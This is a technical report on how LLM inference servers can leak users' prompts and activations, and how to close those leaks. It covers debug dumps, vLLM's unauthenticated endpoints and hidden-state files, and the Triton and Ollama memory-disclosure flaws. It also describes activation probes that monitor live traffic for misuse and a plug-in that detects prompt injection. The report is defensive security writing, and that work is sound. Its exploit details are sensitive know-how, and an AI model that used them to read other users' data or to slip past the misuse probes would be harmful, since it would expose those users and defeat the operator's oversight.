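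On NVIDIA hardware, the same option turns on GPU core dumps, which are copies of a program's state that developers can inspect after a failure. SGLang's settings create a dump when GPU code fails. They also let SGLang trigger dumps of scheduler processes still running when it handles a crash. On a server with several GPUs, one failure could therefore produce dumps from GPUs that were working normally.

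A GPU core dump can contain everything in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's CUDA documentation, in *Coredump Attributes Control API*, describes an option, off by default, that leaves GPU memory out. Since CUDA 12.5, NVIDIA has recommended more detailed flags instead. Without such settings, a dump would include the KV cache of every request in progress, plus data left in cache blocks that the engine has freed but not overwritten. On the 40 GB GPU that Kwon and colleagues described, request state would add about 12 GB to the dump.

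The dump would also include the model's weights, or the share of them that the GPU held, so a full core dump is more revealing than a file of hidden states alone. A dump from a single-GPU server would contain everything needed for matching, even if the model is closed.

Developers can find many faults without this memory. Kaichao You's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), a debugging guide published by the vLLM project, recommends flags that leave out main GPU memory, the on-chip memory NVIDIA calls "shared memory" and the per-thread overflow area it calls "local memory". The dump can still help a developer find the instruction that failed, but it also includes registers, which may contain fragments of activations. SGLang's developers don't document whether their default settings include these flags, but they explain that an operator's own core-dump settings take precedence, so an operator can set the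 flags.

SGLang's and You's examples both put crash files in /tmp, a folder that every account on a Linux machine can usually open, so other accounts may be able to read the files unless the operator restricts access. An outsider who crashes the server would still need a way to read its disk.

### Services that return activations on purpose

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US academic project, hosts open-weight models for researchers who lack the hardware to run them. Researchers write experiments with a Python library called nnsight, which sends them to NDIF and returns the activations the researchers chose to save. NDIF limits access with API keys. The activations are computed from text the researchers supplied themselves, so returning them isn't a leak.

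NEAR AI, a commercial service, offers hosted models through an API layer that sits between customers and inference engines. This layer discarded any part of an engine's reply that it did not recognise, including hidden states. *Preserve hidden state fields in chat completions* (satojandro, 2026) proposed keeping these parts and letting customers request hidden states from particular model layers. satojandro wanted them for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. A NEAR AI maintainer replied that none of the engines behind the API had hidden-state output turned on, so the change would have no effect yet. The proposal was still open in late May 2026.

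NEAR AI therefore had two barriers, a switch in the engine and a filter in front of it. satojandro's change would make the filter let through more than hidden states, because it keeps every unrecognised field in a reply. If an engine later returned something sensitive in such a field, the API layer would pass it to customers even though nobody had decided to share it.

### What vLLM's API key protects

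An operator can require an API key in vLLM, but the server checks it only on paths that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference, according to vLLM's security guide. For example, a client needs the key to use the scoring function at /v1/score but not at /score.

The unprotected paths include /invocations, which gives access to the same model functions as the protected ones, and /pooling, which serves models that turn hidden states into a vector or a score. Anyone who can reach the server can therefore run their own text through the model without the key. On servers that generate text, they may also be able to pause the engine, cancel other users' requests or replace the model's weights. The guide lists /inference/v1/generate both as protected and as a way around the key, so operators should test that path on the version they run.

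vLLM's developers don't describe any of these paths as a way to read another user's activations. Development mode is more dangerous. An operator turns it on with one environment variable, and it adds several endpoints that also don't require the key. One of them, /collective_rpc, lets a caller run arbitrary methods on the engine. (RPC stands for remote procedure call, which means running a function in another program.) The engine's worker processes hold the weights and the KV cache. The guide gives no example of someone reading activations through this endpoint, but it mentions no restriction that would prevent it, so an operator should assume that it's possible. Other development endpoints show the server's configuration, clear its caches or put the engine to sleep.

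If the operator has configured profiling, two more endpoints start and stop the profiler in PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for its calculations. The profiler records which operations ran and how long they took. It can also record the sizes of the arrays, but it isn't designed to save their contents. A recording could therefore reveal how many tokens a request contained, but it wouldn't normally be enough to recover the text. vLLM's developers recommend these endpoints only for local development.

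Endpoint plugins can provide similar access to the engine without development mode. These separately installed packages add their own paths to vLLM's server and can call the same function that runs arbitrary engine methods. vLLM loads a plugin only if the operator names it in a setting. Any path the plugin adds outside the protected prefixes requires no key unless the plugin checks for one itself. A plugin can also replace an existing path, such as the one for chat, because vLLM doesn't yet check for conflicts. A malicious plugin could use this to copy every prompt.

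Some endpoint plugins have a second part that runs in the engine's worker processes. vLLM loads this part by default, and approving the endpoint part doesn't restrict it, so an operator has to review both parts.

vLLM also has an optional gRPC interface, an alternative to HTTP for communication between programs. It runs on its own port and has no authentication or encryption.

SGLang lets an operator set a separate admin key for updating weights, clearing the cache and viewing server information. Customers use the ordinary key to run the model and can't control the server with it. Fuller logging can record users' text, and SGLang's developers say an operator must set an admin key before anyone can change what a running server logs.

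By default, SGLang sets neither key and accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. To serve other machines, operators often change its address to 0.0.0.0, which makes it accept connections from every network the machine is on. If they do this without setting a key, anyone who can reach the server can use it. The commenter on Dutch-voyage's proposal posted a test command that used 0.0.0.0, set no key and turned on hidden states. A firewall may have protected the machine, so the command isn't evidence of a leak, but anyone who ran it on a public server would expose the model's hidden states.

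The admin key also doesn't restrict access to hidden states, because clients request them through the ordinary generation endpoint. Once the switch is on, an ordinary key is enough. A related project, SGLang-Omni, doesn't protect its admin endpoints unless the operator sets a key. SGLang-Omni's *RL Admin Control* explains that this keeps the software compatible with older setups. These endpoints carry only metadata and short summaries, while large arrays travel by other routes, so access to the endpoints would not by itself give an outsider any activations.

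### How often such interfaces are public

Two internet scans give indirect evidence of how often operators leave such interfaces open. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for public services built with 15 popular tools. By April 20, 2025, they had found 320,102 services, including 155,423 running Ollama and 6,077 running vLLM. The total includes chat interfaces, image generators and programming notebooks as well as inference engines. It also can't be treated as a number of machines, because 6,206 of the services shared one domain name and two IP addresses.

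A public service may still require a password or key, so Hou and colleagues sent requests without credentials to a sample of services for most of the tools. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 (80%) responded, compared with 10 of 362 vLLM services (2.8%). If this rate holds for all 6,077 vLLM services, about 170 were open, but an estimate based on ten responses is very uncertain.

The scan can't show how many of these servers would have returned hidden states. SGLang was not among the 15 tools, and none of the categories that Hou and colleagues used for their 158 endpoints covered hidden states or engine debugging. They found that more than 40% of the services used unencrypted HTTP. If one of those servers returned hidden states to a legitimate client, anyone who could observe the network traffic between them could read the vectors.

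The other scan covered DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA monitoring tool. It reads each GPU's temperature, workload, memory use, power consumption and errors, and publishes them over HTTP for other monitoring software to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that the company Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026. Lava found more than 2,000 servers with a public exporter, which together reported over 12,000 GPUs. None required authentication, and all sent their data unencrypted.

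About a quarter of these servers also exposed debugging endpoints for profiling the exporter. Lava's researchers found the same endpoints when they ran NVIDIA's official container, a ready-to-use package of the software, without changing anything, so operators may not have turned them on by mistake, as the researchers had first assumed. Some profiling requests stay open for as long as the caller chooses, and each one uses memory. An outsider who sent enough of them could crash the exporter and perhaps slow down AI programs on the same machine.

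NVIDIA published a security bulletin for the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, on July 28, 2026 and rated its severity 8.2 out of 10. Lava had found vulnerable servers in real use, but Help Net Security doesn't report any attacks on them. Version 4.8.2 fixes the flaw, and current versions leave profiling off by default.

DCGM Exporter reveals telemetry (hardware measurements), not activations, and its profiling endpoints describe the exporter's own program, which doesn't process prompts. But the case shows that operators can expose a debug interface without knowing it exists. In SGLang and vLLM, an operator has to turn the debug features on, while in the affected exporter they only had to make the monitoring port public. It may also be unclear who is responsible for checking for this. Lava linked 71 of the public exporters to the cloud provider Voltage Park, which said its customers had installed all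 of them.

Neither Hou and colleagues nor Help Net Security's account of Lava's research reports a confirmed theft of hidden states through a debug endpoint. Neither scan was designed to find such thefts, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has happened. A theft could also be hard to notice, because a request for hidden states has just one extra field and otherwise differs from an ordinary request only in getting a very large reply.

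### Closing the interfaces

vLLM's developers recommend placing the engine behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside requests and forwards them. The proxy should have an allowlist, which means that it forwards only requests for paths that customers need. This blocks /invocations, the development endpoints and any unexpected plugin paths, as well as paths that a later version of vLLM might add. It works only if clients can't bypass the proxy. A firewall should therefore allow only the proxy to reach the engine's HTTP port, and should keep outsiders away from the gRPC port and the ports that servers use among themselves.

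SGLang returns hidden states through the same path as ordinary replies, so the proxy has to check the contents of messages as well as their paths. It can reject requests for hidden states or expert routing, and pass on only the parts of a reply that it recognises, as NEAR AI's layer did. Limiting the size of replies would provide another check.

Operators can also keep debug features out of their production software. A launch script could check for the hidden-state switch, dump folders, hooks, development mode, profiling and unapproved plugins, and refuse to start the server if it finds any. It would have to check environment variables as well as launch options, or it would miss settings like FlashInfer's log level. Developers who need activations can use a separate server with test prompts.

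Operators who still want crash files from production can tell CUDA to leave GPU memory out of core dumps, save the files in a folder that only the engine's account can read, and delete them on a schedule. Before sending a crash file outside the company, they should check it for user text and API keys.

Separate admin and customer keys limit what someone can do with a stolen customer key. SGLang separates them once an operator sets an admin key, and vLLM operators can add the separation at the proxy. A company that wants to offer hidden states to researchers can run a separate server for them with its own keys, so that ordinary customer keys can't be used on an engine with hidden-state output turned on.

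## vLLM's hidden-state extraction: activations written to files

vLLM can write a model's hidden states to files while it serves requests. The feature, called hidden-state extraction, is off unless an operator configures it, and vLLM's developers meant it for training and research. If an operator turned it on for a server that handles customers' requests, it would record every prompt the server received. It is therefore a setting that would leak data if misused.

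### Why operators want the files

Extracted hidden states are mainly used to train draft models for speculative decoding. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so they need many examples of those states for training. Schmitt-Ulms describes two older ways to collect them. Developers could run the large model in Transformers, a model library, but they lost vLLM's speed, and small differences between its hidden states and vLLM's could cause bugs. They could also patch vLLM, but then they often had to turn off features such as prefix caching and repair the patches whenever vLLM changed.

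vLLM's documentation also suggests the files for distillation and for studying how a model works internally.

### How vLLM extracts hidden states

vLLM could already pass hidden states from a large model to a draft model, and it could already copy KV caches out of the GPU. Extraction combines these two abilities:

1. The operator chooses which layers to record.
2. vLLM sends those layers' hidden states to a dummy draft model, which doesn't predict any tokens.
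3. The dummy model's attention layer stores the hidden states in its own cache, as if they were keys and values. vLLM's *extract hidden states*, a page of code documentation, confirms that this layer computes no attention.
4. A connector, the part of vLLM that moves KV caches, copies the stored hidden states to a file.

A cache designed for keys and values can also hold hidden states because both have one entry per token, and each entry depends on the text before it. vLLM can also reuse the stored hidden states when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. A file should therefore include the vectors for a service's private instructions even when those instructions were already cached, whereas SGLang omits the vectors from its replies in that case.

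The extra cache takes up GPU memory. Hidden states from four layers of Qwen3-8B need 32 KiB per token, which adds 22% to the 144 KiB that the ordinary KV cache needs.

The files are also large. Schmitt-Ulms's figure of 268 MB (8,192 tokens × 4 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes) is for one request's file, so a server that received one such request per second would write about 23 TB a day.

### What a file contains

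Each file has two entries:

| Entry | Shape | Size in this example |
|---|---|---|
| hidden_states | Tokens × layers × hidden size | 268 MB |
| token_ids | One whole number per token | 64 KiB, at 8 bytes per number |

The token IDs take up a tiny part of the file, but anyone who reads them can recover the whole prompt without inverting the hidden states or having the model's weights. If the model is open-weight, deleting the token IDs would not make the file safe, because a reader could still recover the prompt by matching the hidden states.

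The file can also reveal the start of the reply. By default, a launch script in Speculators, vLLM's library for training draft models, records an early layer, a middle one, a late one and the last one. The last layer's vector for the prompt's final token determines the scores for the reply's first token. vLLM saves this vector before the model's final normalisation, so anyone reading the file would have to apply that step before calculating the scores. The current version of vLLM can also save the reply's tokens and hidden states if a client asks for them.

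### The default settings

By default, vLLM names each file after its request and saves it in /tmp, where other accounts on the machine may be able to read it.

vLLM returns the file's path to the client, not the file itself. This works well in training, where the client usually runs on the same machine or shares its storage. In vLLM's example client, the training program sends a prompt, asks for a single token of output and gets the path back. It can then read the file and delete it. A customer on the internet would also receive the path, but couldn't normally open the file.

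That customer couldn't delete the file either. vLLM's documentation is written for clients that delete the files themselves, and it lists no setting that deletes old ones. On a public server, the files would accumulate until the operator removed them or the disk filled up.

For online use, the documentation recommends a folder such as /dev/shm, which Linux keeps in the server's memory. This makes reading and writing faster, and a restart clears the folder. But other accounts can usually open /dev/shm, so storing the files there doesn't by itself restrict who can read them.

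Clients can also ask vLLM to save a file at a path of their choice. vLLM ignores such requests and logs a warning unless the operator has allowed custom paths. Its developers advise operators to allow them only for trusted clients, because a custom path can point anywhere on the server. An untrusted client could damage other files or fill a disk. It could also save the file somewhere it can read, such as a folder that a web server publishes, to obtain any private instructions the service added to the prompt.

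### Changes between versions

Schmitt-Ulms dates the feature to version 0.18.0, but vLLM's *extract hidden states*, an example in the version 0.17.0 documentation, already uses it. At first, vLLM saved hidden states only for the prompt's tokens and had to wait while each file was written. The example for version 0.20.1, in vLLM's *Extract Hidden States*, still read the files without locking. By version 0.23.0, vLLM wrote files in the background with eight threads and used locks to stop other programs from reading unfinished files.

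Saved replies and custom paths were added after version 0.23.0, whose documentation mentions neither. A newer vLLM can therefore record more of a conversation than an older one, and a client can request the extra recording without any change to the server's settings. An operator who reviewed the feature before an upgrade should review it again afterwards.

vLLM 0.18.0 introduced a security flaw, CVE-2026-44223, which lets a client crash the server but doesn't leak activations. According to OSV's *GHSA-83vm-p52w-f9pw* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the flaw arose when vLLM's developers reorganised the code that connects the dummy draft model to the engine. After the first decoding step, the reorganised code returned two columns of tokens where the engine expected one.

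When a request used a setting that penalises repeated words, the engine tried to combine arrays of different shapes and failed. One such request stopped it permanently. OSV's entry rates the severity 6.5 out of 10 and lists no effect on confidentiality.

The flaw affects only servers running versions 0.18.0 to 0.19.1 with extraction turned on. Version 0.20.0 fixes it by keeping only the first column. Operators who can't upgrade can turn extraction off or remove the penalty settings from requests at a proxy. The US standards agency NIST published the flaw's record, *CVE-2026-44223* (2026), on May 12.

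### Other tools that capture activations

Ko and colleagues at IBM maintain a plug-in that can capture much less data than vLLM's own feature. A configuration file specifies which layers, attention heads and token positions to record (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). An analyser then reduces the captured values to a result such as a risk score.

One of their examples detects prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The plug-in captures queries and keys from 41 attention heads, and the analyser uses them to calculate how strongly the model attends to its original instructions. A low score suggests an attack. The example keeps only the last token's query, but the calculation also needs the keys of earlier tokens. If an operator saved the captured data to disk, the file would contain part of the prompt's KV cache, and someone with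 the model's weights could try to recover the text by matching.

For one layer of Qwen3-8B, the hidden state of the last token takes 8 KiB however long the prompt is, compared with 64 MiB for all the tokens of an 8,192-token prompt. It is also harder to reconstruct the prompt from the last token's state alone, although a classifier might still predict facts about the writer from it.

IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the plug-in's code page, lists three ways to deliver the captured data: through a remote procedure call, on disk or in the host's shared memory. A remote procedure call can deliver the data without writing it to disk, but the receiving program still gets the raw activations before the analyser reduces them to a score.

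*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents a tool for checking whether someone has altered a model's safety training. It uses a simpler recipe, adding a hook to vLLM that saves the last row of the array passing through the chosen layer to a fixed file in /tmp. This works when the model processes one test prompt at a time. On a busy server, the array holds tokens from every request in the batch, so the file would contain a vector from whichever user's request was last in the batch.

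DMI, a research tool from the University of Maryland, captures far more. Yu, Xiong and colleagues built it to record almost any value inside a model without slowing the server much, as they describe in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026). At each chosen point, DMI copies the values into a separate buffer on the GPU, and the model keeps running. A program on the host then moves the data from the buffer to memory or storage in the background. They measured a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% in offline batch processing and about 6% on average in a moderately busy online service.

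ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, written by DMI's developers, compares DMI with vLLM's feature on Qwen3-4B. vLLM's feature captured 37 arrays of hidden states per request. DMI captured about 438 arrays in each pass through the model, including queries, keys, values, next-token scores and token IDs, and recorded about 13 times as much data per token. If the same ratio held for Qwen3-8B, DMI would record nearly 4 GB for a 1,000-token prompt.

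Operators have a reason to turn off slow debugging tools after use. They could leave a tool with 6% overhead on permanently, so they would have to rely more on rules about what it may record. DMI can help them apply such rules because it lets them choose which points in the model and which requests to record. Its developers designed these filters for limited bandwidth. If the GPU produces data faster than the host can remove it, DMI can either pause the model or stop recording some requests. An operator could also use the filters to exclude customers who haven't agreed to recording.

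### Probes that monitor live traffic

AI companies also use activations to detect misuse of their models. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and estimates, for example, whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. A linear probe, the simplest kind, calculates a score w · h + b for each token, where h is the hidden state and the company has learned w and b from labelled examples. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed h. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe covering every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. Checking the same token with the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would take about 8 billion.

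In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Their best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model that read the prompt, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. They also tested a system that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and otherwise sends the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash for classification. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

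Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They ran it as a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system evaluates live requests without affecting the replies. A linear probe checked every exchange as the model wrote its reply and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

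A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so Anthropic's system uses a running average. Suppose a probe gives five tokens the scores 0, 6, 0, 6 and 6, and each new average is half the new score plus half the previous average. The averages are 0, 3, 1.5, 3.75 and 4.875. With a threshold of 4, the system would not flag the text at the isolated 6 but would flag it at the fifth token. The system needs to store only the latest average, so it can discard each hidden state after scoring it.

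### Storing activations or computing a score

Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from probes that used every layer. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, saving every layer's output would take 288 KiB per token, while a running average of the probe's score takes 4 bytes for the whole conversation. Computing the score inside the engine therefore removes most of the storage and most of the privacy risk.

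An operator that is allowed to keep the text of old conversations doesn't need to save activations to test a new probe on them or find out why a probe made a mistake. It can run the text through the model again later and recompute the activations. The text also takes up far less space and is easier to search and delete. If the operator isn't allowed to keep the text, it shouldn't keep the hidden states either.

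Developers need activations to train a probe. They can get them from synthetic conversations or from real ones that users have agreed to share. For example, Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic data.

Some tasks need only statistics about many requests. In the vLLM forum thread *Is there a hook/flag to capture activation statistics during inference*, an operator wanted to compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. This works better with information about the activations that real traffic produces, but the operator wasn't allowed to keep customers' data. They asked for running statistics, such as the largest and average values at each vector position, without storing prompts, replies or hidden states. Statistics from many users reveal much less about any one of them than the original vectors do, but statistics from only a few requests could still be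 revealing.

A saved warning that a named customer asked about cyberattacks is also sensitive, even without the conversation. Saving a score for every token could reveal more than the operator expects, because someone with the model and the probe could in principle test which tokens produce those scores. Saving only the final decision, or one score per conversation, avoids this.

### How the files compare with request logs

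Inference engines can also log the text of requests. SGLang leaves this off by default and offers four levels of detail. Level 0 records only metadata, level 1 adds settings such as how randomly the model chooses its words, level 2 adds part of the input and output, and level 3 records the full input and output. An operator who turns logging on without choosing a level gets level 2, which logs some of the users' text. SGLang can send these records to the console, a folder or both.

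vLLM has its own request logging, but operators configure extraction separately, through the options for speculative decoding and KV transfers. Turning off request logs therefore doesn't stop vLLM from saving token IDs and hidden states. An audit that searched only the logs for customers' text could miss the files, because they contain numbers instead of readable words.

The table compares records of one 8,192-token prompt, using Qwen3-8B's dimensions and assuming about four characters of text per token.

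| Record | Approximate size | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full text log | 33 KB | The whole prompt, directly |
| vLLM's file with four layers | 268 MB | The whole prompt, from the token IDs |
| The same file without token IDs | 268 MB | Nearly the whole prompt, by inversion |
| Last token's hidden state from one layer | 8 KiB | Possibly some facts about the prompt or its writer |
| One probe score | 4 bytes | How likely the prompt is to be misuse, according to the probe |

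### Retention, access and deletion

Operators can avoid most of these problems by running extraction only on a separate server, with text they have permission to use. If they need to run it on a server that handles customers' requests, the rules for the files should be at least as strict as those for stored prompts.

The files should go in a folder that only the engine and the training program can read, and custom paths should stay off. A proxy should remove vLLM's KV-transfer settings from customers' requests so that customers can't ask for saved replies or choose a path. It should also remove the file path from the response.

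Encrypting the disk protects the files if someone steals the disk or the company discards it. It doesn't protect them from another account on the running server, because the operating system decrypts the files for any program with permission to open them. The company also needs to encrypt copies it sends elsewhere. Schmitt-Ulms expects future connectors to send hidden states directly between devices, including across machines. This would avoid leaving files on disk, but the hidden states would need the same isolated network as vLLM's other transfers between machines.

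The operator should run its own deletion job on a schedule, because a client may crash or lose its connection before it deletes a file. The job also has to cover copies, because the launch script in the Speculators library saves hidden states in one folder and the training software may then move them. If a user asks the company to delete their data, staff will need a record of which request IDs belong to that user, because vLLM names the files by request. Custom file names would make the user's files harder to find.

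Privacy law generally applies to information about people in any format. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a prompt contains personal data, vLLM's file does too, because its token IDs encode the same text. The limits on how long a company may keep personal data would then apply to the file, as would people's rights to see their data or have it deleted.

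It is less clear whether hidden states without token IDs are personal data. Under the GDPR's recitals, that depends on whether the company or someone else could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board took a similar approach to trained models, which it considers anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from them is insignificant. The opinion doesn't cover activations from individual requests, but if the same reasoning applies to them, the success of matching makes it hard to call hidden states from an open-weight model anonymous. A single probe score reveals far less, but it can still be personal data if the company stores it with a customer's name or account number.

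## Triton and Ollama: flaws that let outsiders read a server's memory

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found flaws in Triton and Ollama that let an outsider read part of a server's memory through ordinary features, with no debug tool turned on. Other researchers found that vLLM's error messages revealed memory addresses. The developers have fixed all these flaws.

The flaws involve host memory, not GPU memory. Two involve the heap, the part of a program's memory that it allocates and frees as it runs. A busy server's heap can hold text from many users, including text left over from finished requests.

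| Software | What an outsider could get | Hidden states or KV cache | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | Data that the server exchanges with its Python backend | Not reported | 25.07, and 25.08 for a related flaw |
| Ollama | Prompts, system prompts and environment variables from the heap | Not reported, and probably in another process | 0.17.1 |
| vLLM | The address of an object in memory | No | 0.14.1, and 0.23.1rc0 for newer interfaces |

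Researchers have shown that the Triton and Ollama flaws can cause leaks, but the companies that found the flaws don't report any attacks on real services. The Ollama flaw did affect many servers that outsiders could reach.

### Why Triton uses shared host memory

Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, can run models built with many frameworks. It passes each request to a backend, a component that runs one kind of model. Researchers at the security company Wiz studied the Python backend because it is popular and several other backends depend on it.

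Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that this backend has a C++ part that handles requests and a process, called a stub, that loads and runs the model's Python code. Because the two run as separate processes, neither can directly read the other's arrays.

The two parts could send each other data over a local connection, but copying large arrays takes time. Eight colour images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, stored as 4-byte numbers, take up about 101 MB. The backend instead uses shared host memory, a region that the operating system lets both processes use. One process writes an array there and the other reads it.

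On Linux, the region appears as a named file in /dev/shm, the same folder that vLLM's documentation recommends for extracted hidden states. Its name includes a long random identifier that an outsider could not realistically guess.

Triton also lets a client on the same machine pass data through shared memory. The client creates its own shared region, puts its input there and gives Triton the region's name. Triton reads the input from the region and can write the output to it, so the client doesn't have to send large arrays over the network.

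### How an error message gave access to the region

Wiz's researchers found that a very large request could cause an error in the Python backend, and that Triton's reply to the client then included the full name of the backend's private memory region. OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) describes a matching flaw, in which a very large request exceeds the shared memory limit and may disclose information, and rates its severity 7.5 out of 10.

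Knowing the name was useful because Triton didn't check who owned a region before using it. The client feature accepted the name of any region, including the backend's private one. A client could register that region as if it had created it, then read and change the backend's memory by sending ordinary requests that used the region for input or output.

File permissions would not have stopped this, because Triton had permission to open the region and did so for the client. The client didn't need an account on the machine or a password for Triton. The feature was designed for clients on the same machine, but Wiz found that a remote client could misuse it.

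Being able to change the region was more dangerous than being able to read it, because the region also contained control structures, some of which held pointers (the addresses of other data). An attacker who changed a pointer could make the backend access memory outside the region. Wiz's researchers describe this and forging messages between the two processes as possible ways to take over the server, but they withheld the technical details.

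Two other researchers, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang, reported a flaw in Triton on June 3, 2025, less than three weeks after Wiz contacted NVIDIA. Triton's SharedMemoryManager also put sensitive information in an error message. Zero Day Initiative (2025), a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, later published details of the flaw.

### What Triton's region contained

The Python backend uses the region for both inference and its own internal messages, so an attacker could expect to find other users' input and output tensors (arrays of numbers or text) there. For a language model, these might be prompts and replies, or the token IDs that encode them. Wiz warns that an attacker could intercept users' data but doesn't mention hidden states or KV caches.

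The region normally wouldn't contain hidden states or KV caches, because the stub process uses them to run the model and the C++ part needs only the result. They would pass through the region only if they were the model's output, for example if an operator had split a model in two and the first half returned hidden states for the second.

An attacker who took over the server could read more than the shared memory region. Code running inside the stub process could read whatever the model's own code can read, which may include the weights and the KV cache. So the flaws could have exposed activations, but reaching them would have taken several more steps than reading the region.

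### What NVIDIA fixed

Wiz reported the flaws on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA released patches on August 4. Wiz's researchers advise operators to update both Triton and the Python backend to version 25.07. They don't say whether NVIDIA fixed the flaws by removing the name from the error, adding an ownership check or doing both.

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) covers nine flaws, including one that lets a request make the Python backend read past the end of an array. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists CVE-2025-23334 as a flaw of this kind. It is one of three identifiers in Wiz's chain, which Wiz named after another of them, CVE-2025-23319.

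On September 17, 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that an attacker could still find and access the region in version 25.07 and corrupt its contents. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329* lists versions before 25.08 as affected. The severity score reflects only the risk of a crash, with no effect on confidentiality. Operators should still install 25.08 or later.

### How Ollama copied its memory into a model

Ollama lets people run open-weight models on their own machines, and companies also use it as a shared internal service. A client can upload a model file and have Ollama create a new model from it. The file is usually in GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights as tensors and records each tensor's name, shape, number type and the position of its data.

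Ollama can quantise a model while creating it. To do this, it reads each tensor, converts the numbers to another format and writes them to a new file. It calculates how many numbers to read by multiplying the dimensions of the tensor's declared shape, so a shape of 3 × 3 × 3 gives 27 numbers.

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that Ollama didn't check whether a file contained as many numbers as it declared. Suppose a file declares a tensor of 100 × 100 numbers at 2 bytes each, or 20,000 bytes, but provides only 200 bytes of data. Ollama reads the 200 real bytes and then the next 19,800 bytes of the heap. It converts all of them and saves them in the new model as if they were weights. Reading past the end of an array on the heap is called a heap over-read.

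Ollama is written mostly in Go, a language that normally stops a program that tries to read outside an array. But Ollama's conversion code used Go's "unsafe" package, which turns this protection off.

The over-read put other people's data in a file on the server, where an outsider couldn't necessarily read it. But Ollama can upload models to a registry, a server that stores models for others to download, and it let the client choose the destination, so an outsider could have the new file sent to their own machine. Ollama doesn't require a password to create the file or to upload it.

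The rounding in quantisation would normally damage any text among the numbers, but Cyera's researchers found that an attacker could avoid this. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on quantisation to make the copied data unreadable.

### Whether Ollama's leak included activations

Cyera tested the flaw on an Ollama server while three users were sending it messages. The copied memory contained users' prompts, system prompts (the instructions a service gives its model) and environment variables. Operators often put API keys in environment variables, so an attacker could use the leak to get into other services. If programmers had connected a coding assistant to Ollama, the heap could also contain their source code and the output of their tools.

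Neither Cyera nor the official record of the flaw lists hidden states or KV caches among the data exposed. This may be because Ollama appears to run each model in a separate process from its main server. According to Factory, a company that makes AI coding tools, the server starts a copy of itself as a runner for each model. Source code from Ollama version 0.9.0 fits this description, because the server keeps a network port and a process handle for each runner.

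The over-read happened in the main server's quantisation code, according to *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The runner computes the activations in its own address space or on the GPU, so the over-read shouldn't have reached them. This is an inference from the design, based partly on an older version, and Cyera doesn't report testing it.

The separation did little to protect users, because their prompts still passed through the main server as plain text on the way to the runner, and an attacker could read them there without inversion. In version 0.9.0 the server could also hold the component that converts text to tokens, so its heap may have contained token IDs as well.

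Embeddings are a likely exception. When a client requests an embedding, a vector that summarises a text, the runner has to return it through the main server. Embeddings usually come from a model's final hidden states, so some values derived from activations could have been in the heap.

### How many servers were exposed

The flaw affects all versions of Ollama before 0.17.1. According to Cyera, the fix compares the declared number of values with the size of the actual data before conversion starts.

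News reports often say that about 300,000 servers were at risk. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* attributes this number to Cyera, which uses it for Ollama servers that anyone can reach over the internet. It doesn't measure how many of them ran a vulnerable version or had other users' data in memory. It is about twice the number of public Ollama services that Hou and colleagues found in April 2025.

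Cyera's researchers write that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but NVD's entry gives the default address as 127.0.0.1, which accepts connections only from the same machine. NVD adds that many operators change this to 0.0.0.0 (all interfaces). The address may also depend on how Ollama was installed, so an operator should check it on each server.

### Why the CVE took two months

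Cyera reported the flaw on February 2, 2026. Ollama's developers replied on February 25 with a proposed fix and asked Cyera's researcher to apply for a CVE. The researcher suggested publishing an advisory on GitHub, which would be faster than applying to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE programme. The researcher also warned that users wouldn't know the update was urgent if Ollama released it without calling it a security fix.

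The researcher applied to MITRE for a CVE on March 2 and asked again on March 26, but still had none a month later. They then turned to Echo, another organisation that can assign CVEs, and received one in two days, 57 days after applying to MITRE. The CVE became public on May 1, 65 days after Ollama proposed its fix.

Many companies use scanners that check their software against lists of known CVEs, but these scanners could not have flagged CVE-2026-7482 until May. Meanwhile, anyone could study the fix in Ollama's public code and work out the flaw in older versions.

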